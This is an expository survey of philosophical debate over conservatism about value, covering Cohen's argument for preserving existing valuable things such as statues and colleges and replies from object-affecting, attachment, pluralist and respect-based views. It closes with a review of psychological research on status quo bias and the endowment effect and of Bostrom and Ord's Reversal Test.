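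The two are connected, because if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we shouldn't be indifferent to how well things go for it. From this Nebel derives object-affecting conservatism:

*If a thing has status-value, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its survival is good for it, even if something no less worth caring about for its own sake could replace it.*

Both conditions matter. Survival would be good for the Nazi Party, in the sense that things can go well for a party, but it is not worth caring about for its own sake. Pleasure is good for its own sake but lacks status-value. We want pleasure to exist for the sake of those who feel it, and nobody cares how things go for the pleasure itself, so we are free to exchange a good sensation for a better one.

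A replacement would also have status-value and a good of its own, but Nebel argues that its own good gives us no reason to create it. Nebel starts from a principle that many philosophers accept about people, that coming into existence can't make anyone better off. If a woman had never existed, that wouldn't have been worse for her, because there would have been no her. Nebel applies the same reasoning to anything that can fare well or badly. Melting the town's old statue to make a new one would be bad for the old statue, but keeping the old one wouldn't be bad for the new statue, since the new statue would never exist. The town may still have a reason to make the new statue if people would enjoy it, and it can weigh that reason in the usual way.

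The principle about coming into existence is disputed, and Nebel cites criticism of it by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Another worry is that if existing is never better for a thing than not existing, survival can't be good for anything. Nebel replies that we should compare whole lives. If a woman dies at forty, her life as a whole is worse than if she had lived to eighty, even though she is not badly off after her death. She exists in both histories, so we can compare how well off she is in each. A friendship that lasts ten years but could have lasted thirty is worse off in the same way.

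This view can explain the regret that Cohen left unexplained, because we regret a loss *to the statue*, which no other statue can make up for. It also gives us reason to spare the unseen wilderness, even if no one could ever be acquainted with it. If a drawing can have a good of its own, the view has the right implications for the chalk drawing too. Someone who scrubs it away an hour after the artist finishes harms it, but keeping it forever might not benefit it, because its good may depend on what the artist intended or on the qualities that make it beautiful. Similarly, interrupting a conversation can harm it even if making it endless would not benefit it.

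#### Does a statue have a good of its own?

Much depends on whether things can really be good for an object. On the narrowest position Nebel sets out, things can be good only for people and other sentient beings. This seems too restrictive, since water and sunlight are good for a plant. Richard Kraut holds that things can also be good for artefacts and purposeful activities, for instance by helping them achieve their purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson went furthest, allowing that things can be good for any inanimate object. In her view, human wants determine what is good for an object that isn't an artefact, such as a boulder. Nebel prefers the broader positions but doesn't insist on them.

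Nebel also appeals to ordinary judgements. Chipping pieces off a sculpture is bad for it, so grinding up the whole sculpture must be worse for it. But people also say that damp is bad for banknotes, and nobody concludes that we should care about a banknote for its own sake. Nebel can accept this, since a banknote would lack status-value, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that a sculpture has it. A sceptic will say that the sculpture differs only in mattering more to us.

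A college is a harder case still, because we have to decide what is good for it. If achieving its purpose is what is good for a college, and the purpose of All Souls is research, then the outside funding that worried Cohen could be good for All Souls. Nebel would need to count the college's character as part of its good to get the answer he wanted, so that a more productive All Souls with a different character would be worse off. That may be true, but it is hard to see how we could show it without first assuming that the character is worth preserving.

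Nebel anticipates that some readers will accept object-affecting conservatism only for people and animals. Those readers could then add attitudinal conservatism to cover statues and colleges, or conclude that nothing justifies our reluctance to replace them. Object-affecting conservatism states only a sufficient condition for having a reason to preserve something, so it does not rule out other such conditions.

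Quigley asks why we should call the principle conservative. If ecosystems are worth caring about for their own sakes, we could say that they have moral rights, or some weaker claim on us. We don't usually call people conservative for refusing to kill one person to make room for a happier one. The objection is partly about labels, since a right against destruction would protect existing ecosystems just as Nebel's reason does. But it also suggests that Nebel's explanation works best where ordinary morality already forbids replacement, and is less convincing for things like the bronze statue.

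One can argue for preserving irreplaceable things without deciding what is good for them. Westeren's 2025 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics defends the widespread view that some things have irreplaceable value and applies it to climate policy. The thesis starts from common, human-centred beliefs about value. Westeren argues that because climate change is urgent, policymakers can't hope to change these beliefs in time and should take account of them instead. This gives governments some reason to respect the belief that some losses have no substitute, even if officials doubt the theories behind it.

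### Attachment as part of a contented life

Even if Scheffler is right that anyone who values things will favour what exists, we might still wish we didn't. Biologists can explain why people tend to eat too much sugar, but the explanation doesn't make the habit wise. Quigley thinks philosophers have passed too quickly over whether favouring what exists is justified, and tries to answer that question with the least developed part of Cohen's essay, the idea of accepting the given.

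Quigley first loosens Scheffler's account by replacing acquaintance with familiarity. We become familiar with a thing by dealing with it regularly and with some attention. One person gets to know a car by spending weeks rebuilding its engine, another a house by living in it for years. But a scholar too absorbed in work to notice the surroundings may live somewhere for a long time and form little attachment to it. Unlike acquaintance, familiarity plainly comes in degrees. It can also outlast its object. You are no longer acquainted with a demolished childhood home, but if it were still standing, you could find your way around it in the dark.

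If familiarity is what matters, it can favour possible things as well as actual ones. Quigley imagines someone who has spent many years designing a dream home, down to the decor. Friends who want to build this person a house should build that one, not a very different house that is slightly more valuable, even if they can predict that the owner would come to prefer the other. The dream home has never existed, yet it attracts the same loyalty as an old home. Nebel counted this kind of result against attitudinal conservatism. Quigley accepts it and explains the usual bias towards existing things psychologically. Existing things are much easier to become familiar with, and sometimes we have little choice about it, as when someone takes in a stray dog for a few days and can't bear to give it up.

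Quigley also drops the requirement that the object be valuable. Cohen had a favourite pencil eraser, which he didn't think was especially good, and he classed his fondness for it as personal valuing. For Quigley it is the same fondness that people feel for statues. People attached to something bad, such as an unjust law, are also being conservative about it, though they have no good defence. In sadder cases, people settle innocently into a way of life that later turns out to be unjust. One example is suburban housing, which Quigley considers bad for both fairness and the climate. The residents may have to give it up, but breaking their attachment still harms them in a way that counts morally.

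The justification is that people who accept nothing as given are likely to be miserable. In Quigley's example, someone who loves a spouse but is ready to leave for a similar person with slightly better features has missed something, and will probably never be content. The same goes for someone who is always comparing every friendship, job and home with the alternatives. This is a claim about happiness, although Quigley allows that readers might prefer to call accepting the given a virtue or a duty.

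Quigley suggests a multiplier to show how such a bias might work. A moderate conservative treats a familiar thing as worth 1.2 times its actual value. The town's old statue, worth 100, then counts as 120, so the town will replace it only with a statue worth more than 120. In Bader's notation, Δ(*x*) is 0.2*x*. An extreme conservative who used a multiplier of 3 would accept only a statue worth more than 300, which Quigley regards as indefensible.

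Anyone who uses the multiplier has already made the comparison, but much of the benefit of contentment comes from not comparing. A husband who works out that another woman scores 115, multiplies his wife's score by 1.2 and decides to stay has not accepted anything as given. Quigley therefore offers another model, in which conservatives start to ask whether something better is available only after they have suffered a certain amount, and the more conservative they are, the more they will put up with first.

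Quigley calls the theory "somewhat deflationary", and it leaves out much of what Cohen wanted. It implies no conflict between conservatism and maximising value. Breaking an attachment is bad, being able to form attachments is good, and a careful maximiser will count both. In the statue example, the new statue scored 105 after the town had subtracted everybody's grief, so the sum already includes the direct harm of breaking the attachment. The only value left to consider is that of being people who don't constantly do such sums. Quigley thinks this can sometimes justify declining an improvement even after we have noticed it, as a way of refusing to live by comparison. But the theory provides no reason to protect a statue that nobody would miss, and it depends on whether contented people are happier than strivers, which is a question for psychologists.

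On the attachment theory, Quigley would also have no further reason to keep the conservative disposition if people would live better without it. Quigley finds it hard to imagine that they would, but thinks it "only appropriate that conservatism should not defend itself".

### McPherson's broader stance

McPherson was already using the name "existential conservatism" in 2019, but not for the principle that Nebel took from Cohen. McPherson meant an attitude to the world as a whole, a settled habit of looking for what is good in the world as it is, appreciating it and trying to keep it. That world includes nature and our own talents as well as what earlier generations built. McPherson contrasts this attitude with that of the radical progressive, who finds the present disappointing beside an imagined future, and that of the person who longs for a lost golden age. The underlying question is whether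 life is worthwhile in the face of evil and suffering, which McPherson calls the problem of cosmodicy. McPherson finds the answer largely in gratitude, and borrows from the writer G. K. Chesterton the ideal of never taking things for granted.

McPherson uses this attitude to support Cohen's unargued claim that it would be "insane" to want mastery over everything. If everything is open to revision, nothing limits what we choose. But choices matter only when some ends are important whether we choose them or not. Someone who had mastered everything would therefore have no reason to choose one thing over another, and nothing left worth wanting. This is quite a powerful argument that value doesn't depend on our will. It is less useful against a maximiser, who already thinks that value limits our choices and merely wants more of it.

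In *Homemakers*, an essay on McPherson's later book *The Virtues of Limits*, Smyth (2024) argues that the attitude is ambiguous. McPherson might mean that we should affirm the world whatever it is like. Smyth admits to having this temperament but thinks it would be disastrous in politics, because people with it would have opposed vaccines, anaesthesia and the metal plough. Or McPherson might mean that we should affirm only what is good in the world. That is sensible, but Smyth can't think of a political philosopher who would disagree. Even a revolutionary Marxist admires some existing things, such as solidarity among workers.

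McPherson's 2019 essay supports the milder reading. McPherson describes a great deal of evil that we should reject, and says that the attitude does not merely affirm the status quo. In McPherson's view, conservatives are distinctive because they count their blessings before deciding what to improve. Smyth objects that starting there settles very little. McPherson holds that justice requires everyone to have enough, and at one point refers to a household income of $75,000 as "enough". In 2013, nearly 70 per cent of Americans lived in households with less. Someone could appreciate everything good about the United States, accept McPherson's standard and conclude that the country needs a revolution in the distribution of income.

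Smyth considers whether Cohen's principle could specify what gratitude for the world requires, and objects that the principle would forbid people to build houses on any site that contained something of value. This objection is too quick, because other reasons can outweigh Cohen's, and the need for houses often will. But Smyth is right that gratitude for the world doesn't settle whether a town should melt its statue. A grateful citizen might keep the old statue, or might be thankful for a sculptor who could make a better one.

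The table therefore leaves out McPherson's attitude and covers only the accounts that imply verdicts about particular things. "Yes" means that an account gives some reason to preserve the thing or, in the last row, to create it.

| Case | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine statue that the town loves | Yes | Yes | Yes, if statues have status-value and a good of their own | Yes |
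| An opera house that others love and you don't | Yes | Only through harm to others | Yes, on the same conditions | Only through harm to others |
| A masterpiece or ecosystem that nobody values | Yes | No | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| Wilderness that nobody has reached | Yes | No | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| A pleasant sensation, when a better one is available | Yes, implausibly | No | No | No, unless someone is attached to it |
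| An ordinary pencil eraser that its owner is fond of | No | No | No | Yes |
| A dream home that exists only in drawings | No | No | No | Yes |

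## Can the same cases be explained without conservatism?

Every account in the table assumes that people who keep the old statue are turning down something more valuable. A maximiser can question that assumption by replying, as Sass anticipated, that readers never really accept the stipulated scores of 100 and 105. They picture a statue that has stood in the square for two centuries and sense that its past is worth something. If its looks are worth 100 and its past another 12, the old statue is worth 112 and the new one 105, so the town should keep the old one simply because it is more valuable.

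This reply works only if a thing's past can add to its final value. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argued that utilitarianism can account for most appeals to irreplaceability, but can't in principle justify preserving things that are irreplaceable because of their history. If we judge acts only by the welfare they will produce, a perfect fake that gives visitors the same pleasure is as good as the original. But a consequentialist can count goods other than welfare. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argued that a thing's intrinsic value might depend partly on its relations to other things, and sometimes even on its usefulness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005), in *A Distinction in Value*, add that we can't reduce this kind of value to the value of states of affairs that include the thing, and that those states owe their value to the things in them.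 So someone can agree with Cohen that the value belongs to the statue itself, and still think the town should choose whichever statue has more value.

Sass applies this to All Souls. The college's odd traditions may have final value, and they also raise morale among the fellows, so modernising them might lower the total value even if the college then looked more like a modern research university. The same method gives a sensible answer about an old building that is full of asbestos and likely to burn down. The town compares the building's total value with that of its replacement and chooses the greater. Conservatives have no test as simple as this, although Sass points out that the maximiser's test is easier to state than to use, since we often have to rely on intuition to decide how valuable something is. This also weakens the maximiser's reply, because anyone who can set the value of the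 statue's past at 12 because 12 gives the right answer could explain any judgement. The maximiser needs some independent account of what history adds.

### What history adds

Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, offers an explanation without conservatism. Matthes proposes that an object is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable *in the same way*. A stolen umbrella is replaceable because another umbrella would give you what you want. Its history is unique, but so is every object's. If a unique history were enough, everything would be irreplaceable, which Matthes calls the proliferation problem.

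Matthes objects that, on Cohen's account of particular value, any two things with intrinsic value each have a value as *that* thing which the other lacks. Cohen avoids saying the same of umbrellas only by restricting particular value to things with intrinsic value, and Matthes sees no reason for the restriction except that it fits the cases Cohen wanted to explain. Even those cases seem to fit it badly. If a child steals the wild flowers you have just picked, you can pick another handful from the same field and regret nothing, though the first flowers were beautiful. And an ugly bracelet from a friend can be irreplaceable without having any intrinsic value. Cohen could call the bracelet a case of personal value, but that wouldn't cover antiquities, which people value for a history that isn't their own.

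The flower example is a weaker objection to Cohen than it seems. It shows that we would accept one bunch in place of another, but Cohen mainly asked whether we have a reason not to destroy one thing to get another. Matthes agrees that we can have a reason not to destroy something even if we would accept a substitute for it. Two Warhol prints from the same series might be perfect substitutes, but it would still be very bad to throw one on a bonfire.

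Historical value and irreplaceability often go together, but neither requires the other. On Matthes's account, a fact about an object's past matters only if it helps make the object valuable in some particular respect, and several objects can share such a fact. A collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played can swap one for another, unless the collector specifically values the one from Woodstock. Matthes also imagines a grandfather's ring that splits into two rings, each with the same past. Either could replace the other, yet each would be as precious an heirloom as the original. The last umbrella in the world, by contrast, would be irreplaceable but valuable only as a tool.

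Matthes argues that historical objects give us a connection with the past that we can't get in any other way. For example, the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence connects us with the eighteenth century because it existed then. The connection has to be of a significant kind and with something significant, so we needn't treasure a piece of lint that survived the Great Fire of London. This requirement makes the value of the statue's past less arbitrary. Famous speeches given beneath the statue would add value, but its age may add very little if it spent two centuries in a warehouse. It doesn't follow that the town must keep a statue with a valuable history. *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes's doctoral dissertation, questions the common assumption that we must preserve whatever we value for its history.

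Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, puts more weight on the fact that some losses are permanent. Nothing made from now on can have the property of being painted by Michelangelo. Bradford holds that an object's value is irreplaceable when a property of this kind is central to what makes the object good. Requiring the property to be central keeps too many things from counting as irreplaceable. Specks of dust help to colour a sunset, and each speck has a unique past, but other specks would have done just as well. The grime on a nineteenth-century Shaker chair is different, because two hundred years of household use produced its patina, and fresh grime would make it a fake.

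It seems to follow that while Michelangelo was alive, a sculpture's value would not have been irreplaceable just because he had made it, since he could make others. That fits the weak reaction to the *Eve*, which he might have destroyed for something better as soon as he finished it. Bradford's account can therefore explain a difference that was awkward for Cohen.

Bradford's account also departs from simple maximising. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. If all but one disappeared, Bradford thinks, we would have much stronger reasons to protect the last one, even though it would contain no more value than it does now. Bradford therefore separates the *amount* of irreplaceable value in an object from its *degree*, which rises as fewer objects share the crucial property, roughly as 1/*n* for *n* objects. A maximiser might answer that the last violin carries an extra good, the existence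 of at least one Stradivarius. Bradford doesn't claim that irreplaceable value outweighs everything else, and accepts that nobody has to live on thin gruel for life to save a mediocre painting by Thomas Kinkade. Bradford also doesn't fully explain why such value calls for preservation, beyond the fact that we can't make more of it.

### Several kinds of value

A maximiser can also explain regret without giving history special weight. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien argues that our judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour conservatism over standard theories of value that have no bias towards existing things. Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic kinds of value, could explain those judgements without such a bias.

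Suppose All Souls has two kinds of value, the scholarship it produces and the character of its common life, and outside funding would greatly improve the first but slightly harm the second. A pluralist can think the funded college would be better overall and still regret what the fellows gave up, because more scholarship doesn't restore a lost way of living together. Someone who misses a concert to attend a better dinner has the same reason for regret, and we wouldn't call that person a conservative. If we can't compare the two kinds of value precisely, it may be unclear whether the funded college is better, and the fellows could refuse the money without knowingly choosing the worse option.

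This is a strong reply to the third premise of Cohen's argument, that people who care only about value see nothing to regret once a replacement has made up the loss. That premise is true only of people who think all value is of one kind. But pluralists can explain regret more easily than refusal. If the funded college is better overall, a maximising pluralist must take the money, even with regret, while Cohen thinks the fellows may have enough reason to decline. Pluralism also gives no reason for regret when the replacement has at least as much of *every* kind of value as the original.

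### Preserving and creating

Sass grants the maximiser most of this, then asks whether the reason to keep a historic thing is only as strong as the reason to create one like it. In one case, a town could demolish its cathedral to build a theme park. The park would bring jobs and give the children something to do, but many people would keep the cathedral. In a second case, a town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the park. The new cathedral would eventually have the same historical significance as the first town's, and planning rules would delay the park until then. In this case, it seems reasonable to build the park.

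Sass illustrates the pattern with numbers. Let *x* be the cathedral and *y* the theme park.

| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral (*x*) | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park (*y*) | 95 | 95 |

A town with neither the park nor the cathedral should build the park, because its reason to build the park has strength 95 and its reason to build the cathedral has strength 90. A town that already has the cathedral should keep it, because its reason to preserve the cathedral has strength 98, which exceeds the 95 for building the park. Whether this counts as conservatism depends on how the value of each thing relates to these reasons. If value matches the reason to create, the park is worth 5 more than the cathedral. If it matches the average of the reasons to create and to preserve, the park is worth 1 more. Either way, the town has stronger reason to keep the less valuable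 thing. But if value matches only the reason to preserve, the cathedral is more valuable, and a maximiser would also keep it. Sass finds this reading implausible, since consequentialists usually think of value as something to bring about.

The maximiser can reject the intuition, with some reason. It is hard to believe that an unbuilt cathedral is certain to matter to people centuries from now, and a reader who doubts this will value it less without saying so. The maximiser can also accept the intuition and say that existence itself adds value. Sass finds this odd, and asks why existence should add value to a cathedral but not to a cinema. Bader adds that the replacement will exist too once somebody makes it. If existing adds 10 points to a statue's value, the town's old statue rises from 100 to 110, but the new one will rise from 105 to 115, so the town should still melt the old one.

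Sass prefers to explain the difference in terms of respect. Philosophers use "recognition respect" to mean giving a thing its due weight when deciding what to do. A town that pulls down a war memorial to make room for roller coasters shows disrespect for its heritage and for the dead, but a town that decides to build the roller coasters and a much smaller memorial may not, because we can't disrespect a heritage that doesn't yet exist. Sass also suggests that staying connected to one's heritage is a virtue and part of a good life. A consequentialist could try to count respect as one of the goods to promote, but filling a town with as many future monuments as possible doesn't seem like a way to respect its past.

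Respect might also explain why we regret some losses more than others. It would seem strange for an executive to weep over an old office after moving to a slightly better one, even if the old office had generated enormous wealth. But if a town has room for only one memorial and replaces a small one with a memorial to a far more important war, it seems right to carry out the demolition solemnly. The explanation is less convincing for Sass's other example, a painter who paints over a good picture to make a great one. A critic might reasonably mourn the good picture, but if it existed only briefly, it had hardly become part of anyone's heritage. A pluralist could explain the critic's regret more simply, by pointing to features of the good picture that the great one lacks.

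### Mirrored Histories

Cohen's claim was about existing things of any age. In a passage that Matthes quotes, he says that even if an artist finished a picture five minutes ago, "there's a reason not to destroy it" for its pigment. Neither historical value nor respect for heritage can explain that reason. Conservatism's distinctive claim is that, even after we have counted history and every other kind of value, a thing's existence gives us a further reason to keep it. To test this claim, we need a pair of cases that differ only in whether the thing already exists.

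O'Brien first has to make the thesis more precise. According to Quigley, one version favours any *independently existing* thing, so it covers future things that will exist whatever we do, as Cohen's own view does.

Conservatives also have to refer to times in their thesis. A bias towards whatever exists at some time or other doesn't favour either of two histories that contain the same thing. Conservatives need to say that if a valuable thing exists at one time, there is a reason for it to go on existing *afterwards*. They must also deny that there is a matching reason for it to have existed *earlier*, or the bias would apply equally to the past and the future.

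This matters in the Mirrored Histories case, described earlier, which compares two endless histories. A valuable thing perishes at a moment *t* in the first history and begins to exist at *t* in the second. Suppose the thing is a statue, the only valuable thing in the universe, and its value never changes and doesn't depend on its age. Someone wakes at *t* without knowing which history is real and wonders which to hope for.

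A maximiser has no reason to prefer either history, because each contains the same value for equally long. Pluralism doesn't provide one, since both contain the same statue with the same kinds of value, and the description rules out any contribution from the statue's history. Conservatives, however, should hope for the second history. In the first, the statue existed before *t*, so there was a reason for it to continue, and its destruction went against that reason. Nothing in the second goes against such a reason, because the statue's earlier absence wasn't the loss of anything that existed.

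The person who wakes at *t* may just want to be around the statue. O'Brien removes this motive by changing the times slightly, so that the person lives alongside the statue in both histories. In one, the statue appears just before the person first becomes conscious, and in the other, it perishes just after the person's consciousness ends. Anyone who still prefers the history without the destruction can't be hoping to see more of the statue.

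O'Brien claims that the case favours conservatism over a wide range of rival views, though not all of them, and allows that a different explanation of apparently conservative judgements deserves consideration. One could, for instance, prefer histories that improve to histories that decline. This preference gives the same answer as conservatism about the mirrored histories, since the second goes from nothing valuable to something valuable and the first does the reverse. But it gives the opposite answer about the town, where melting the old statue for a better one would be an improvement. Or one could think that destroying something valuable is bad in itself, which would count against melting the statue too. That is closer to what Cohen wanted, but it treats the destruction as what we should avoid and doesn't explain why the statue itself gives us a reason to keep it.

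Quigley doubts that so abstract an intuition could explain ordinary loyalty to existing things. O'Brien anticipates this doubt by offering the case partly as a test of how strong the intuition is. For many people it may be quite weak once the statue has no past, no admirers and no rival. A weak reason could still settle a close choice between the five-minute-old picture and a marginally better one, but it would rarely justify keeping a cathedral that had nothing else in its favour.

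## Is it rational to favour a thing because it already exists?

People who hesitate to melt an old statue are also reluctant to part with coffee mugs they have just received. Psychologists and economists usually treat this reluctance about mugs as a mistake. If the same mistake explains our judgements about statues and colleges, those judgements are poor evidence for conservatism, which Cohen himself called a bias. Bader raises a separate objection that doesn't depend on psychology. He argues that someone who follows the rule *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*) may have to regret an exchange beforehand and welcome it afterwards.

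### Portfolios, mugs and car colours

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the student imagines inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses between investing in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, nobody has invested the money yet. In the other versions, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and switching would cost almost nothing. Of the students who read the neutral version, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. The figure rose to 47 per cent when the great-uncle had already bought the bonds, and fell to 21 per cent when he had bought something else.

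Only 19 students read the version that produced the 47 per cent figure, but most of the other questions followed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the results and estimated that if two options were equally popular in a neutral choice, making one the status quo would raise its share from 50 to 59 per cent. With four equally popular options, the status quo's share would rise from 25 to 38.5 per cent.

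Another question measured the bias in money. Students played the head of a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a better-placed newer one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those who started in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4 per cent to move, while those who started in the older one would accept a rent increase equivalent to only 10.1 per cent on the same scale. The students seemed to add something to the value of whichever building they were in, much as Δ(*x*) adds to the value of a statue.

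Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe a similar gap among 77 students at Simon Fraser University. One group received mugs and considered selling them at various prices. A second group considered buying mugs at the same prices, and a third chose between a mug and the money at each price. The median seller wanted $7.12, while the median buyer would pay $2.87. The choosers faced the same outcomes as the sellers, since both would leave with either a mug or some money, but their median price was $3.12. So the gap came mainly from the owners' reluctance to give up their mugs, not from the buyers' reluctance to spend.

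*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), by the same three authors, reports that the effect persisted in markets where people had a chance to learn. In one such market at Cornell, half of the students received mugs at random, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in four rounds.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In a survey of Californian electricity customers that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 60 per cent of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent wanted the unreliable supply at a 30 per cent discount. Among customers who already had the unreliable supply, 58 per cent preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent would pay 30 per cent more for the reliable one. Perhaps these customers had learned to live with power cuts, but that can't explain the results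 of the mug experiments.

*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated some of the 1988 questions with two groups of Americans recruited online, of 311 and 316 people. It found a clear bias in the questions about research budgets, investments and academic jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. The original students had shown a strong bias about the car, with 53 per cent choosing red when they had already ordered red, compared with 22 per cent in the neutral version. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the results may differ between questions because of the problems people imagine a change would bring. Changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer, whereas someone thinking about a new job may worry about moving house or disliking their colleagues, even if the question doesn't mention these things. Some of the apparent bias may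 therefore be ordinary caution.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kahneman and colleagues favour loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, proposes that people keep what they have unless they have a motive to change. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia, which they could easily swap for one from the other city. More than 85 per cent kept their coin, although they would have lost nothing by swapping. The same might happen with mugs if people have only a vague idea of what a mug is worth, and any sum between about $3 and $7 feels roughly equal to it.

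Inertia could explain part of our reaction to Sass's two buildings of exactly equal value. We leave the old building alone because we would gain nothing by exchanging it for the new one. But inertia wouldn't explain why we would regret the exchange if someone else made it for us.

### Older and better

Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall have studied a bias that doesn't depend on owning anything. They think people tend to assume, without much reflection, that existing things are good and that long-standing things are better. In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students at the University of Maine read a short essay that gave the age of acupuncture as 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years, depending on the version. The older the students thought acupuncture was, the more highly they rated it. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* reports that people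 also prefer policies, trees and consumer goods they believe are older.

Favouring a thing because it has existed for a long time isn't always a mistake. A treatment that people have used for 2,000 years may have lasted because it works, but it is harder to see how a painting's age could make it look better.

Cohen's view doesn't justify these higher ratings, since he never claimed that existing makes a statue more beautiful. A town that overrates its old statue has the wrong value for *x*, and if it then adds Δ(*x*), it favours the statue twice. The same problem can arise with laws and institutions. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, found that people rated a policy as more attractive if they thought it was already in force.

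In other experiments, people are reluctant to lose what they have even though they don't overrate it. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which about half of 63 students received pens. Those who received pens rated them no more attractive than the others did. But when everyone could choose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 per cent of those who had a pen chose the pen, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. This is closer to what Cohen describes, because the students seem to have minded losing the pen more than its attractiveness would explain. But hardly anyone thinks pens are worth preserving for their own sake.

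### The Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for the status quo. They accept that people who keep their mugs may just have grown attached to them, which needn't be irrational. They are concerned with people who misjudge which outcome would be better, and they propose two tests for this error.

The Reversal Test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. We ask them whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that when a quantity can vary widely, there are usually few points at which a small change either way would make things worse, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were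 already at one of them.

Their main example is human intelligence, but the test applies to institutions too. A fellow at a college of eighty fellows might oppose electing ten more because the college would be worse for it, and then oppose the bursar's proposal to shrink to seventy for the same reason. The fellow would then need to explain why eighty is the best number.

The fellow could have good reasons for keeping the college at eighty. Perhaps it has tried other sizes and settled on eighty because it works. New rooms might cost more than the extra fellows would contribute, or the fellow might see a small chance that a bigger college would fall apart. Bostrom and Ord discuss such reasons, and the view that we should benefit only people who exist or will exist whatever we decide. They point out that the drawbacks of a transition are temporary while the benefits may be permanent, and that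 surprises can be good as well as bad.

The Double Reversal Test is useful when someone defends the status quo by pointing to the drawbacks of changing it. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison disappears, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Nobody would pour more poison into the water to prevent this. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving people the treatment if there had never been any poison, so the treatment would have been good in that case too.

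The fellow who objected to ninety colleagues faces a similar argument. Suppose the college can't fill ten of its posts and creates ten new ones to keep its numbers at eighty. Years later it fills the vacant posts too, which brings it to ninety. If the fellow wouldn't then abolish ten posts to get back to eighty, it is hard to believe that ninety fellows are worse than eighty. A value conservative could reply that there is some reason to go back to eighty, but a stronger reason not to dismiss ten colleagues. Bostrom and Ord mean to compare only the consequences, whereas the conservative also cares about what people must do to existing things to bring those consequences about.

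### A good reason behind the preference

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses "status quo bias" without implying a mistake. If we would lose a preference for something on learning that it wasn't the status quo, that is good evidence of the bias. Nebel argues that such a preference can be fully rational.

The fact that something is the status quo is not by itself a reason to favour it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, without accidents, expense or confusion. Parliament seems to have no reason to refuse just because people drive on the left now. But sometimes we have a deeper reason to favour a thing, and we have it only because the thing already exists. Cohen's principle would supply such a reason.

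The fellow can therefore answer the Reversal Test without claiming that eighty is the ideal size. Eighty people have developed a way of living and working together, and either proposal would damage it. If the college had always had ninety fellows, the same person would have defended ninety. Bostrom and Ord might see this as a symptom of bias, but a person with a good reason to preserve what exists would behave the same way. Nebel calls this defence only a partial rescue, because the reasons for changing may still be stronger.

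Cohen thought he could avoid the Reversal Test because it concerns beliefs about consequences, and he didn't claim that keeping an existing thing has the best consequences. Nebel thinks this doesn't follow, because doing what we have reason to do may itself make an outcome better. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. If we count only deaths, it seems better for you to take it. But Nebel thinks the outcome in which you leave it with her may be better overall, partly because you have acted rightly. Similarly, a town that keeps its statue may bring about a better outcome partly because it had reason to keep the statue and acted on that reason. Many consequentialists will find this circular, since they think we have to know which outcome is better before we can know which act is right.

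It is also hard to say what is wrong with status quo bias without making a claim about value. Many economists avoid judging what people want, and criticise preferences only when they result from ignorance or confusion. But in many of the experiments, people knew as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. A critic might instead call the bias arbitrary because it depends on a trivial distinction. Nebel replies by imagining Negative Nancy, whose main aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. The distinction between negative and positive charge is as important as any in physics, but her aim still seems arbitrary, because there is nothing good about counting the particles. If that is what makes a preference arbitrary, critics of status quo bias have to show that we have no good reason to prefer existing things, which conservatives deny.

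None of this shows that conservatism is true. Nebel assumes Cohen's principle and acknowledges that the paper doesn't give a new argument for it or defend it against objections. Nebel also warns that people may give the principle too much weight or use it to rationalise preferences they already have. This is especially dangerous when the status quo is unjust.

### What the experiments leave open

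The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that status quo bias is so persistent that we would expect people to have conservative intuitions even if conservatism were false. This should make us less confident in those intuitions. If people are reluctant to give up pens, their reluctance to give up statues doesn't need a special explanation, and the Mirrored Histories case may also be less persuasive than it first seemed.

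But a tendency that misleads us in some cases may not mislead us in others. Someone who fears all snakes is right to fear adders, even though grass snakes are harmless. The experiments show that we favour existing things even when we have no good reason to, but Cohen claims that we sometimes have one. He also argued from what it means to cherish something, and the mug experiments don't show which of his premises is false. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that people who dislike change can accuse those who welcome it of a bias towards the new.

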